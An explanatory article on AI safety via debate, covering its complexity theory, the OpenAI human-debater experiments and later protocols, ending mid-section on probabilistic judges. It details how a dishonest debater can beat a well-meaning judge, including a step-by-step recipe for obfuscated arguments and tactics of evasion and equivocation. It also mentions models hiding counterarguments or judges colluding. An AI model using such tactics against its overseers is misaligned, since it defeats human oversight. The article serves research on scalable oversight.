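# AI debate with well-meaning but fallible judges: how false claims survive when refuting them costs too much

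## What AI debate is, and what a well-meaning judge can still get wrong

AI safety via debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that people cannot reliably answer, or even grade, on their own. Two AI systems argue for competing answers, and a human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). It is part of scalable oversight, the research on how to give accurate feedback to AI systems when the people checking their work lack the skill or time to check it fully.

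The proposal starts by sorting tasks by difficulty. People can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block. They can only grade others. Few people could steer a robot through a backflip, for example, but most can see whether it landed one. On still harder tasks, an answer's flaws are too subtle for the grader to notice. A second system can point out such a flaw, but its claim may be bogus, so the first system needs a chance to reply. The exchange continues until the judge has enough information to decide.

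Both debaters see the question and each states an answer, possibly the same one. They take turns making short statements until they reach a limit. The judge then names the winner. The instruction is roughly to reward whoever said the most useful true thing. One side's win is the other's loss, and both learn from the verdict, which serves as their reward. A single model can play both sides in training, much as the board-game program AlphaZero became strong at Go by playing itself. Because human time is limited, Irving and colleagues proposed training another model to predict the human verdicts and letting it judge most of the debates. After training, the system can state its answer without a debate.

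These rules don't force either system to lie, and the hope is that both learn to tell the truth. But to study failures, it helps to assign each debater a side. The honest debater argues for the correct answer and the dishonest debater for an incorrect one. The labels refer only to the answer being defended, so a dishonest debater may be unable to find the flaw in its own argument.

### From a large claim to one checkable fact

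Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, give an example from software. One debater has written a pull request (a batch of proposed changes to a program) that would take a human expert a long time to review. The other debater, the reviewer, claims that a function returns the wrong value on a certain input. The coding debater traces the function on that input and says the value is correct. The reviewer disputes one step of the trace, a call to an external library, saying that the library doesn't behave that way. The coding debater cites the library's documentation. The reviewer replies that the production system runs a version that differs from the documentation. The judge then looks up the version.

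The judge has read almost none of the code. A claim about the whole pull request has been narrowed to a claim about one library by decomposition. This method splits a claim into subclaims that together are meant to establish it, and repeats the process until the judge can decide a piece directly. Such a piece is called a leaf question, after the leaves of a tree. Here the leaf question is which version of the library runs in production.

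A debate follows only one path through this tree. The case for trusting a single path is an analogy with Go. A novice cannot evaluate a professional's moves but can count the score at the end. One game between strong players is decent evidence about the opening move, because either player would have taken a better line if they had seen one. Likewise, a debater who drops an objection halfway and tries another should lose, because the first objection was supposed to be the best one available.

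Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define the target more exactly as the answer from an imagined procedure that writes out every argument and counterargument and puts every leaf question to a judge. The procedure would be too long to run, but a debate between good players is meant to reach the same answer by following only one path through the arguments. They also see a weakness in the procedure itself. A debater can use a term in one sense in one subclaim and in another sense elsewhere, and a judge who sees only leaf questions may approve every subclaim without noticing the inconsistency.

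### The original hope

Irving and colleagues rest the scheme on one claim: "In the debate game, it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." The intuition is that a liar has to keep the lie consistent with every related fact, so the opponent needs to find only one inconsistency. They illustrate this with two players arguing over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The honest player says a certain spot is the cat's green eye. The liar, who has to defend the dog, calls it a blade of grass. The honest player replies that grass would also show green above or below the spot. This narrows the dispute to one pixel, which the honest player reveals.

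"AI safety via debate" treats whether the claim holds in a given setting as an empirical question, and it reports a small experiment. The judge was an image classifier that saw six pixels of a handwritten digit. When the pixels were random, it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. When two debaters took turns choosing the pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false digit it had to name in advance, the judge chose the true digit on 88.9% of images. That is a large gain for a weak judge, but the game lasted only six moves, and both debaters could test thousands of continuations against the actual judge before each move. They could therefore easily find a good reply where one existed.

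### A limited judge and unlimited debaters

The theoretical support for debate comes from complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory different problems demand. Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with an algorithm that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the length of the question. On its own, such a judge can answer only what it can compute. If one debater may offer a solution, the judge can also handle questions whose solutions are easy to check, as with a filled-in sudoku. If an opponent may then object, the first debater wins exactly when some opening move survives every possible reply. Each further turn adds a layer, which gives a formula of the shape

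∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …) = 1

Here q is the question, the x's are the debaters' moves and H is the judge's verdict. The formula means that there is a first move such that, for every reply, there is a further move, and so on, after which the judge accepts. When the number of turns can grow polynomially with the length of the question, formulas of this kind describe exactly the problems in the class PSPACE, which a computer can solve with a modest amount of memory, though possibly over a very long time. So every problem in PSPACE has a polynomial-time judge under whom perfect play produces the right answer.

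For example, suppose a dishonest debater claims that there are 173 primes below 1,024, when there are 172. It must also say how many are in each half of the range, and the two counts must add up to 173. At least one of those counts is therefore false, and the honest debater points out which. They then split that half in the same way, and after ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check the sums and test whether that number is prime.

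If the range grows to all numbers below 2²⁰⁰, the debate takes only 200 rounds, which a patient judge could sit through. But in every round the honest debater has to know which half contains the false count, and the best counting method that Irving and colleagues cite would need around 2¹⁰⁰ steps, more than any computer will ever take. The theorem doesn't account for this limit because it assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power.

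Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy and do not expect practical systems to solve everything in PSPACE. The later prover-estimator paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues calls the assumption of all-powerful debaters too strong. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) points out that the honest side may have to simulate an exponential number of steps. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) proves that the judge need only inspect a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's length, but it also assumes all-powerful debaters.

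Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026) observe in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* that a winning strategy can exist without anyone being able to find it. They also expect an AI system's advantage over people to lie more in what it has learned about the world than in raw computation. The PSPACE result therefore shows that the judge's workload need not be the obstacle, but it doesn't guarantee that a trained system can carry out the honest debater's winning strategy.

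### What "well-meaning" grants

A well-meaning judge wants the correct verdict, follows the rules of the debate, and doesn't take bribes or collude with either debater. A model that stands in for the human judge is assumed to be well-meaning too. This rules out a case that Buhl and colleagues worry about, in which a simulated judge deliberately misreports human judgement, perhaps in collusion with the system in training.

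*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019) gives several reasons why well-meaning judges can still give wrong answers. They may be biased or lack the necessary knowledge (a malpractice case may require both medicine and law), and some questions need more computation than a person can manage, especially in a hurry. Judges also vary, so two judges, or the same judge on different days, may answer the same question differently. They also have beliefs and intuitions that AI systems could learn to exploit, a failure that *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) calls judge hacking.

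A judge's good intentions still help. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once someone exposes the bias can reach an unbiased verdict, and if a judge can check facts but doesn't know where to look, the honest debater can show them. But if a judge welcomes whatever confirms the bias, debate makes matters worse. The 2019 paper therefore suggests that debate might work above some threshold of judging ability and fail below it, but says the threshold is only an intuition. Neither the 2018 nor the 2019 paper claims to settle whether ordinary people are above or below it.

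For proofs, the theory treats the judge as a human oracle, a black box that answers single questions and can't be inspected in any other way. The UK AI Security Institute's post *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* models the oracle as a function that takes a question and returns a probability distribution over answers, which allows for judges who vary. Classic theorems let a weak checker verify the work of one powerful but untrusted machine, but Brown-Cohen and colleagues note in the 2023 paper that the main ones fail once the computation may consult a black box. They get around this by making two machines compete.

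With such an oracle, the rules of a debate should have two properties. Completeness means that a true claim, properly argued, wins. Soundness means that a false claim loses, or at least earns less. In the 2023 protocol for judges whose answers vary, a true claim defended by an honest debater wins with probability at least 3/5, and a false claim opposed by an honest debater wins with probability at most 2/5, however clever the other side is. Repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict widens the gap. The two properties are in tension in practice, since a judge who rejected every claim would have perfect soundness but be useless.

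### What it costs to refute a claim

The cost of finding is the computation that the honest debater needs to locate the flaw. For example, companies and governments have lost millions to misplaced commas in long contracts. Finding such a comma requires reading every clause carefully, but anyone can see the problem once someone points it out.

Once a debater presents a refutation, the judge needs time and attention to understand it. An accountant may know exactly which line of a tax return is wrong, yet need an hour and four other forms to explain the error to the client. Irving and colleagues imagine a harder case, in which a debate has 100 statements and the judge can hold only three in mind at a time. The judge can easily check each step but still can't understand the whole debate.

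Settling the leaf question on which a debate ends can also take expertise, time or an experiment. If two plumbers disagree about whether a pipe leaks inside a wall, the homeowner may understand both of them, but somebody still has to open the wall. In research, the leaf question may be a matter of judgement. The 2023 paper describes a debate over a review of studies on caffeine and learning, in which one side leaves out a study because of a clear methodological flaw and the other disputes the flaw. The protocol sends that question to human raters, who have to be paid for their time.

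A false claim can be easy to refute on two of these counts and prohibitively hard on the third. The prime-counting debate requires little work from the judge but an impossible amount from the honest debater. In the leaking-pipe debate, both plumbers found the point of dispute within minutes, and the hard work falls to the judge. Giving the judge more time therefore wouldn't help in the prime-counting debate, and a more powerful honest debater wouldn't help in the leaking-pipe one.

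### How a false claim can win anyway

A false claim may win before a well-meaning judge for any of the following reasons, and more than one may apply in the same debate.

- A refutation exists but costs more than the debaters or the judge can pay. The extreme case is the obfuscated argument, which contains a flaw that neither debater can locate at affordable cost even if both know that one exists. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes this as a major obstacle for earlier theoretical work on debate.
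- The judge got it wrong by chance. Judge noise is random error that differs between judges or occasions and shrinks when the organiser averages many answers. Buhl and colleagues expect it to wash out over the course of training.
- Judges share the mistake. Asking more of them does not remove such systematic error, and Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, in *Confirmation Bias*, name evaluators' own biases as one source of it.
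- The honest debater could have afforded the refutation and missed it. It may have overlooked the flaw, or found it and presented it badly.

The last of these is easy to underrate. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) reports on debates between skilled human debaters about the contents of a story, and sorts the judges' wrong verdicts by cause. In 46% of the wrong debate verdicts, the honest debater could have made better use of the evidence in the story. In 38%, the judge missed a clear argument that the honest debater had made. These categories overlap because one verdict could fall into several. Still, nearly half of these errors can be explained without assuming that a better refutation would have taken too much effort.

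Buhl and colleagues also warn that a model in training may avoid certain good counterarguments to keep humans from learning about them. To the judge, this looks the same as an oversight, and both can look the same as a flaw that would take too much work to find. In each case, the judge only sees the honest side say that something is wrong and fail to show where.

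## How a false claim survives when no one can find the flaw

In 2019 and 2020 a team at OpenAI tested debate with people playing the AI systems. They ran debates, looked for tricks that let the dishonest debater win, changed the rules to block each trick, and tried again. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes the work of late 2019, and *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what followed. New rules dealt with most of the tricks, but none stopped the obfuscated argument, whose flaw neither debater can find.

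### The debaters, the judges and the questions

Debaters who understood physics well argued before judges who did not, to mimic the gap between a capable AI system and the person who supervises it. The debaters were team members and paid contractors. Most of the questions came from *Thinking Physics*, a book of short puzzles that require careful thought but little calculation. In one puzzle, an ice cube with a large air bubble inside floats in water. When the ice melts, does the water level fall, rise or stay the same?

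Barnes and colleagues wanted questions that careful judges often got wrong but that the debaters could answer reliably, for reasons they understood. A question about slinkies (coiled spring toys) caused trouble because videos showed the right answer but nobody on the team could easily explain it. The team wanted rules that put dishonesty at a clear disadvantage, so they aimed for judges to name the right answer more than 90% of the time, after at most ten minutes with the debate.

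The first judges came from Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs, and many of them rushed. The team then brought in better judges who could question the debaters. The debates still didn't work reliably, even when smart and motivated judges spent about an hour on them, so carelessness can't fully explain the failures. To pass screening, later recruits had to score five out of five on critical reasoning and get at least one answer wrong on an easy physics quiz. This selected for people who paid attention but couldn't simply solve the problem themselves.

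By August 2020 the team had trained honest debaters and wanted stronger opponents. In *Looking for adversarial collaborators to test our Debate protocol* (2020), Barnes asked for volunteers who knew physics, were "very good at argumentation and deception", and believed that a dishonest strategy should win.

### Failures that new rules could fix

In the early debates, people wrote whatever they liked, so the dishonest debater could avoid the point. In one exchange, the honest debater asked whether the water level would stay the same if the ice had frozen unevenly, so that its density varied. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. A judge who doesn't know the subject can't easily tell an evasion from a fair request for clarification.

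The remedy was to hold the debate in structured rounds. Each debater states a few claims in support of an answer and objects to some of the opponent's claims. The next round covers only one of the disputed claims. Whoever wins the last round wins the debate. Under the rules of late 2019, a debater had 250 characters for a claim and its two to four supporting claims.

This let a dishonest debater make several claims that were each true but together gave a false impression, leaving the honest debater no single false claim to attack. So the team added a meta-debate to every round about which answer is better, given everything both sides put forward in that round. If the claims are true but don't support the answer, the honest debater can argue that in the meta-debate. The team also stopped asking judges whether claims were true, since some claims ("the king of France is bald") have no clear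 yes or no answer, and instead asked which of two answers was better.

Ambiguous words were harder to deal with. One dishonest debater argued that when air escapes from a floating iceberg, the iceberg sinks lower, its displacement (the amount of water it pushes aside) increases, and the tub overflows. If "the iceberg" means only the ice, its displacement does increase, but this doesn't make the tub overflow. If it means the ice and the air together, an increase would make the tub overflow, but there is no increase. The dishonest debater could defend whichever step was attacked by choosing the meaning that made that step true.

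Cross-examination prevents a debater from switching between meanings of an ambiguous statement. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the organiser saves a copy of the system, and the opponent can later ask that copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which half of the argument is now under attack, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. If it answers differently on different tries, the opponent can show the judge the contradiction. Human debaters can't be copied, so the researchers devised substitutes, such as going back to the earlier point and replaying the debate whenever an answer surprised the opponent. In theory, cross-examination also extends what debate can decide, when debaters have unlimited computing power, from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes questions whose full proof may be exponentially long.

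When chance decided which debater chose the next claim to examine, the dishonest debater could also keep returning to the same question, and the debate might never reach anything the judge could settle. The team introduced recursion payments, under which a debater gives up a little of its score to choose where the debate goes next. Barnes explained on the podcast AXRP (2021) that this favours honesty because a debater who knows where the opponent's mistake is can reach it after a few such choices and win back more than it gave up, while a debater attacking a sound argument keeps losing score without reaching a mistake.

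Finally, the debaters were often uncertain and had to state probabilities. Suppose the honest estimate for a claim is 98% and the dishonest debater says 99.99%. If the judge rewards whoever was closer to the outcome, the dishonest debater wins 98% of the time. The team therefore used a scoring rule that measures how strongly the outcome supports one debater's figures over the other's. Under this rule, the dishonest debater gains very little when the claim turns out true but loses much more when it turns out false, because they gave that outcome a 0.01% chance, 200 times lower than the honest debater's 2%. These larger losses outweigh all the small gains.

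The debaters also had to make their answers conditional on earlier ones. If an argument rests on A and B, the honest debater may know that at least one is false but not which. Giving each a 50% chance of being true doesn't express this. Under the revised rules, the debater can say that A is 50% likely and that B has a 0% chance if A is true.

### The failure that remained

Several of these remedies rely on the honest debater knowing where the flaw is. A debate about two water pipes, in which Barnes played both sides, was an early sign that this can fail. She was fairly sure that, without friction, the water must squirt equally far from both pipes, because otherwise someone could build a perpetual motion machine. For the dishonest side, she used Bernoulli's principle, which relates a fluid's speed to its pressure, to argue that one pipe had higher pressure and so squirted farther. As the honest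 debater, she believed this argument was wrong but could not say why.

In that debate, the point about perpetual motion might have persuaded a judge anyway. But the judge would then have had to weigh two whole arguments against each other, which debate is meant to avoid. Under the rules of the time, an argument counted as correct if the opponent couldn't show a flaw in it.

A year later, Barnes and Christiano reported that, as far as they could tell, someone could build such an argument for every physics question they were studying. They published examples about an iceberg, a circular train track and a ball on a string. Each is a tree of subclaims that together support the wrong answer. At every early fork it is unclear which half contains the mistake, and they saw no easy way to find it short of checking every statement in the tree.

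The general worry predated Barnes and Christiano's work. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes misleading arguments that take so long to disprove that the judge runs out of patience and goes with a first impression. Their colleague Irving had also discussed cases in which the best play was beyond any debater's computing power. Barnes and Christiano's new claim was that people could often produce such cases on purpose, in ordinary language, and make them look like honest play.

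The evidence that obfuscation works in debate is thinner than some later descriptions suggest. Brown-Cohen and colleagues write that it "emerged naturally" in the 2020 experiments, and Buhl and colleagues call it the main way debate could fail to reach the same answers as a full examination of the arguments. Barnes was more cautious on the AXRP podcast, saying "we haven't robustly experimentally shown" that the tactic works. Her team had written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and judged that a person could get good at making them with practice. A reader who asked whether other experts had tried to find the flaws was told that nobody had tested this systematically. The experiments give good reason to take the tactic seriously, but they don't show how often it would beat a strong opponent.

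### How to build an obfuscated argument

In Barnes and Christiano's general recipe, the dishonest debater doesn't need to know where the flaw will end up, or even whether the answer it defends is false.

1. Start with the answer that you have to defend.
2. Choose a related subclaim that is probably true if the answer is right, and about 50% likely to be true if the answer is wrong.
3. Make sure the subclaim has enough substance. If it is false, being allowed to assume it should help you to prove the answer.
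4. Make sure it sounds like something an honest debater would say.
5. Argue that the subclaim is true and that it implies the answer. Then defend these new claims in the same way, and keep going.

In the second step, the subclaim has a 50% chance of being false when the answer is wrong, so the honest debater can only guess where the flaw is. If the subclaim were almost certainly false in that case, the debater would attack it, and if it were almost certainly true, the debater would attack the step from the subclaim to the answer.

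We can state this exactly in formal logic. Let F be the false claim, and let A be a statement that both debaters think has a 50% chance of being true. The dishonest debater asserts both A and "A implies F", written A ⇒ F.

 

An implication is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false. Since F is false, A ⇒ F is false if A is true, and true if A is false. So exactly one of the two assertions, A and A ⇒ F, is false, and the honest debater has an even chance of picking it.

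When the honest debater challenges one of them, the dishonest debater splits again, using further statements B and C that each have a 50% chance of being true. It supports A with B ⇒ A and (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A. It supports A ⇒ F with C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) and (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F). There are now four assertions, and again exactly one is false:

| If A is | and | then the only false assertion is |
|---|---|---|
| true | C is true | C ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
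| true | C is false | (C ⇒ (A ⇒ F)) ⇒ (A ⇒ F) |
| false | B is true | B ⇒ A |
| false | B is false | (B ⇒ A) ⇒ A |

Each row has a one-in-four chance. After ten rounds of splitting there are 1,024 assertions, and 1,023 of them are true. A debate follows only one path through them, so it will almost certainly end on a true assertion.

The error in a false claim can also shrink as the debate goes deeper. Barnes and colleagues describe a counting debate much like the one about primes below 1,024, except that the debaters can count exactly only over short ranges. For longer ranges they have an estimate that is right on average, though they know the true total for the full range. Suppose the dishonest debater claims a total that is 8 too high. It estimates the count for each half, works out how far the two estimates fall short of its false total, and adds half the shortfall to each.

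On average, each half is now 4 too high. The honest debater has the same estimates, so it has to choose a half at random. The average error falls to 2 in the next round, then to 1, and is 1/128 after ten rounds. If the estimates are good, the dishonest debater's count is probably correct by the time the debate reaches a range short enough to check.

### The factoring example

The best-known illustration uses RSA-2048, a very large number that is the product of two secret primes. Fast tests can show that a number is composite, or a product of smaller numbers, without finding any of its factors. But nobody knows an efficient way to find the factors of a number like RSA-2048 on an ordinary computer.

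The debate is about whether RSA-2048 has any prime factors other than itself. The honest debater runs a fast test, reports that the number is composite, and offers a proof that the test is reliable. The dishonest debater claims that there are no such factors. It only has to cover numbers up to the square root of RSA-2048, because a composite number always has a prime factor no larger than its square root. It splits this range at a number X, chosen so that a factor seems equally likely to be on either side, and claims that neither part contains one.

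The honest debater knows that one of the two claims is false. If it picks one, the dishonest debater splits that range in two and makes the same pair of claims again. To attack the right half every time, the honest debater would have to know where the factor is. Anyone who could reliably name the right half could factor the number, because the square root of RSA-2048 is around 2¹⁰²⁴, so about 1,024 correct choices would narrow the range to a single number, the factor. Refuting the claim this way is therefore as hard as factoring RSA-2048, even though both debaters have known from the start that the claim is false.

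The dishonest debater can also make the same complaint about the honest debater's proof, claiming that it contains a mistake somewhere but that finding the mistake would take too much computation.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a real debate, because the two arguments look so different. The proof that the test works is fairly short, and the honest debater might convince the judge that a mistake in it would be much easier to find than a factor of RSA-2048. The opponent's failure to find a mistake would then be good evidence that there isn't one. Organisers could also ban arguments that rest on searches of this kind. Barnes and Christiano are concerned about cases where the two arguments look more alike, and they point out that mathematicians have sometimes believed incorrect proofs for years.

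### Why a true argument can look the same

Every step that anyone checks in a long, true argument turns out to be right, and so does almost every step in a false but obfuscated one. In both debates, one side says the argument is sound and the other says it must contain a mistake somewhere. A different side is right in each debate, but the judge doesn't know which.

Barnes and Christiano wrote out parts of two honest arguments to compare with their dishonest examples. Less than half of the argument already took around 30 statements. At the leaves, the statements not broken down any further, the largest disagreement between the two sides was about 100% versus 96% confidence. The judge often needed to be at least 99% confident to side with the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable to ask.

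Such a demand comes from the scoring rule. Suppose the honest debater gives a leaf a 99.9% chance of being true and the dishonest debater gives it 96%. Under a logarithmic rule, the honest figure scores better only if statements like this one are true more than about 98.9% of the time. A judge who is "pretty sure" has no basis for choosing between them. Yet the difference matters a great deal to the conclusion, because if an argument needs 25 independent steps and each has a 96% chance of being right, the chance that all are right is only 36%.

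Honest arguments can also be messy. The other partial tree, about icebergs, had more than 20 statements, but only one branch had reached a leaf. The honest debater would probably have lost if the judge had ruled on one of those statements as it stood, and would have had to rebuild that part of the argument around the forces on the iceberg. A judge who treated length and awkwardness as signs of dishonesty would have rejected this argument too.

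The judge also cannot evaluate an argument by asking whether it reflects how the debater reached its answer. Even an honest expert may reach an answer through shortcuts and intuitions that a layperson has no reason to accept, and then have to justify it with a longer argument that has little to do with the original reasoning.

### When the failure occurs

For an obfuscated argument to succeed, several things have to be true at once:

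- A small number of flawed steps is enough to make the whole argument fail.
- The argument is so large that an unguided search is unlikely to find one of them.
- Neither debater knows where they are, so the honest debater can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong.
- Honest arguments on similar questions are also long, and also depend on nearly every step. Otherwise the judge could reject all arguments of this shape and lose little.
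- The honest debater can't convince the judge that if its own argument had a flaw, the opponent would have found it.

The factoring example probably fails the last condition. That condition can hold because the opponent wouldn't have found a flaw, because the honest debater can't tell whether the opponent would have, or because the honest debater can tell, but only from experience it can't share with the judge.

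This last possibility undermines an obvious remedy, debating whether the argument is obfuscated. The argument may well look suspicious to an expert. In mechanics, for example, someone who has solved many problems may feel that an approach based on energy will be clean and one based on forces will get messy. But a judge cannot check a feeling that rests only on having seen many similar problems. On AXRP, Barnes added that she could recognise a suspicious approach in mechanics but would have no idea what a reasonable one looked like in quantum physics.

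Another reader proposed that both debaters write out their full arguments in advance, in language the judge can follow, and then quote from each other's text. Barnes and Christiano agreed that this works and said it was close to how they expected debates to be run in practice. But it covers only arguments short enough to write down. This shrinks the class of problems debate can settle from PSPACE or NEXP to roughly MA, the problems for which a checker using random numbers can quickly verify a written proof of manageable length.

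### Short for the AI system, too long for people

How much this matters depends on how long honest arguments become when a person has to follow them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2024) studies cases in which an AI system can reach an answer in relatively few steps that a person can't judge directly. For instance, the system may have learned an efficient rule of thumb from its training data. An argument that shows why the rule is right, in steps a person could check, might be as long as the training data itself.

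According to a widely held thesis, one reasonable kind of computer can simulate another with only a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement is also a computation, so the human version of an argument should be only polynomially longer. It could still quickly become too long to write out, because the polynomial could be n¹⁰⁰.

Debate by decomposition seems to solve this problem. Suppose an AI system reaches its conclusion in 1,000 steps, and a person would need 1,000 smaller steps to check each one. The full argument for a human judge then has a million steps. In a debate, the first debater lists its 1,000 steps and the opponent disputes one. The first debater expands only that step, and the opponent picks one of the smaller steps for the judge to check. The debaters work through only 2,000 steps. More generally, if each of k levels breaks a step into t smaller ones, the debate needs about k ×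 t steps instead of tᵏ.

This saving disappears if the opponent doesn't know which step to dispute. Brown-Cohen and Irving represent what the AI system knows as a second oracle, alongside the human one, that can answer yes, no, or "I don't know". A dishonest debater can build its list entirely from questions to which this second oracle answers "I don't know", and answer them all confidently. In the worst case, exactly one answer is wrong and neither debater can tell which. The honest debater then has to check all 1,000 steps, each of which takes 1,000 smaller steps, so the total is back to a million.

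In the factoring example, a dishonest debater can do this with almost no work. It divides the possible factors into 1,000 intervals and claims that each interval contains no factor. At most two of these claims are false, and the honest debater has to search the intervals to find them. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) similarly describes the honest side as doing no better than random guessing.

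Brown-Cohen and Irving also explored a way for the honest debater to expose the bluff without finding the flaw. In the factoring debate, the honest debater could multiply two large primes and show the result to a fresh copy of the dishonest debater. If the copy claims that this number has no factors either, the honest debater can produce them. Brown-Cohen and Irving call such a problem a trapdoor instance, because whoever made it has a hidden way to solve it. The test works only if the opponent can't distinguish the trapdoor instance from the real problem.

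For some problems, nobody can make a trapdoor instance. One counterexample is the task of finding an input that gives a required output from a cryptographic hash function, which scrambles its input so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. Inventing an example of this task with a known solution is as hard as solving the original. A reader also objected that the copy could just say "I don't know". According to the reply, this would count against the dishonest debater only if the test problem and the real one were related in difficulty, and the post had no useful way to make this precise.

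Factoring may be an unusually severe case. A reply in the discussion below *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that weaker forms of obfuscation are common, as when a debater gives the best answer it has found and knows that more work might turn up a better one. The honest side could often expose these weaker forms if it had more computing power than its opponent. With factoring, a little more effort gains nothing, because a search that hasn't found the factor gives no hint of where it is. Later protocols let the honest debater win without locating the flaw.

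## What a refutation costs the judge and the honest debater

Whether an organiser needs such a protocol depends on which task is the obstacle. The honest debater has to find the flaw, the judge has to follow the explanation, and somebody has to settle the leaf question at the end. Theorists have quantified parts of the effort involved in the first two tasks but have mostly left out the third, which in practice can take the most effort.

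### How little the judge has to read

In "Debate is efficient with your time", Brown-Cohen and colleagues define debate query complexity as the fewest bits, counted across the question and the transcript, that a judge can inspect and still reach the right verdict whenever the honest debater plays perfectly. The transcript can be any length.

They represent the disputed calculation as a circuit, a network of gates that each take two bits and produce one. Each gate is one elementary step. For a circuit with s gates, they prove that

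debate query complexity ≤ log₂(s) + 3

The proof describes a debate that meets the bound. One debater writes down the value of every gate. The other either accepts these values or claims that one gate's value doesn't follow from its two inputs. The judge reads the number of that gate, which takes log₂(s) bits, and then three more bits for the gate's value and its two inputs. If the first debater has lied about the final output, at least one gate must be wrong, so an honest opponent can always point to an error. If the first debater has told the truth, any gate the opponent names will pass the check.

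For a calculation of a million steps, the gate's number takes 20 bits, so the judge reads 23 bits in total. For a trillion steps, the judge reads 43.

The debaters could instead start at the circuit's output and take turns choosing a branch until they reach a single bit of the question. The judge then reads about one bit per level. In a circuit with a million gates arranged in 1,000 levels, that is about 1,000 bits instead of 23. But reading only 23 bits requires a much longer transcript, because the first debater has to write down a million values, nearly all of which the judge ignores.

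The same trick shortens the judge's reasoning. If reaching a verdict takes a long calculation, one debater can write it out and the other can point to a single step in it. Brown-Cohen and colleagues use this to show that, for every problem in PSPACE, the amount the judge must read grows only with the logarithm of the question's length.

A judge who makes q readings, each depending on the last, has at most about 2^q places to look. If every bit of an n-bit question can affect the answer, the judge therefore needs at least log₂(n) readings, and choosing them at random saves at most about three readings. For a question of a million bits, Brown-Cohen and colleagues give a figure of around 20 readings however hard the problem is, but that figure is better understood as the minimum. If the circuit for such a question has a trillion gates, their upper bound is 43 readings.

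All of this assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, so it doesn't account for how hard it is to find a refutation, the difficulty that defeats the honest debater in the debate about primes below 2²⁰⁰. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether the judge would still have this little to read if the debaters had limited computing power, or if some steps needed a human answer.

Bits are also a poor measure of human effort. Checking a gate takes no understanding, but in an argument made of sentences, the judge has to read and understand the disputed step and whatever it relies on, which may be two lines or 40 pages of definitions. Some judges will fail even when the text is short. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, tested debate on code and logic problems and found that it improved on their baselines when the weak judge was above a certain level of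 capability.

### What the honest debater has to do

The protocol in the 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate limits the honest debater's work as well as the judge's. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suppose the argument has T steps, each of which is either mechanical or a question a person could answer. One debater writes out all T steps. The other names a step it considers wrong, and the judge checks only that step, which takes at most one question to a person.

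The honest debater goes through the argument once to find a wrong step. Its work is proportional to T log T, where the logarithm comes from keeping track of its place. It wins even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. For example, if the argument is about a contract with 5,000 clauses, the honest debater checks them all and the judge reads one.

An obfuscated argument can't succeed under these conditions, because the flaw has to be in one of the written steps, and the honest debater has the resources to check them all and can predict what a person would say about each.

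In a second version, the debaters narrow down where the error is instead of writing out the full argument. One debater describes the state of the calculation at the halfway point, the other says which half contains the error, and they repeat this on that half until one step remains. A million steps take about 20 rounds. But the judge has to check a description every round, and each description must include everything the calculation is storing at that point. The judge has little to read if that is a few running totals, but a great deal if it is the contents of a whole library of documents.

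The guarantee comes with the same restriction as when both debaters write out their arguments in advance. It covers only arguments short enough to write down, in steps a person could judge. In their conference slides, Brown-Cohen and colleagues list obfuscated arguments under future work. Their theorem identifies a set of questions on which such arguments can't win, but many of the questions people want to use debate for may fall outside that set.

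The theorem counts only the work a debater does after it has a solution, leaving out any work needed to find one. Inventing a research plan, for example, may take far more computation than checking it. The theorem also assumes that debaters can predict human judgements very accurately, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge may overestimate AI systems' abilities.

The organiser pays for human answers only during training. Once the system is in use, the models still debate, but the organiser trusts the first model's output unless the second model objects. The total cost of human answers therefore depends on the number of training debates and how many questions people answer in each.

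### When people answer the same question differently

So far, every question has had one fixed answer. In the version published in 2024, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a human answer as the result of picking a person at random and asking them, so a yes-or-no question has some probability of getting a yes.

1. At each step, the first debater states the probability that a person would say yes.
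2. Each debater supplies a random number between 0 and 1. They add the two and drop any whole part, so neither can steer the result. If the result is no higher than the stated probability, the argument continues as though someone had said yes, and otherwise as though someone had said no.
3. The second debater can object to a stated probability at any step. The debate then stops, and the judge puts that one question to many people. The first debater wins if the share of yes answers is close enough to the probability it stated.
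4. If there is no objection, the last step of the argument gives the verdict.

In the caffeine review example, the first debater gives a 75% chance that a person would agree the omitted study has a clear flaw. After an objection, that debater wins if close to three-quarters of the raters agree.

Small errors in the stated probabilities could add up over a long argument, so the theorem needs a further assumption, called the Lipschitz condition. It limits how far the conclusion can move when the answers move a little:

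change in the probability of the conclusion < K × largest change in the probability of any answer

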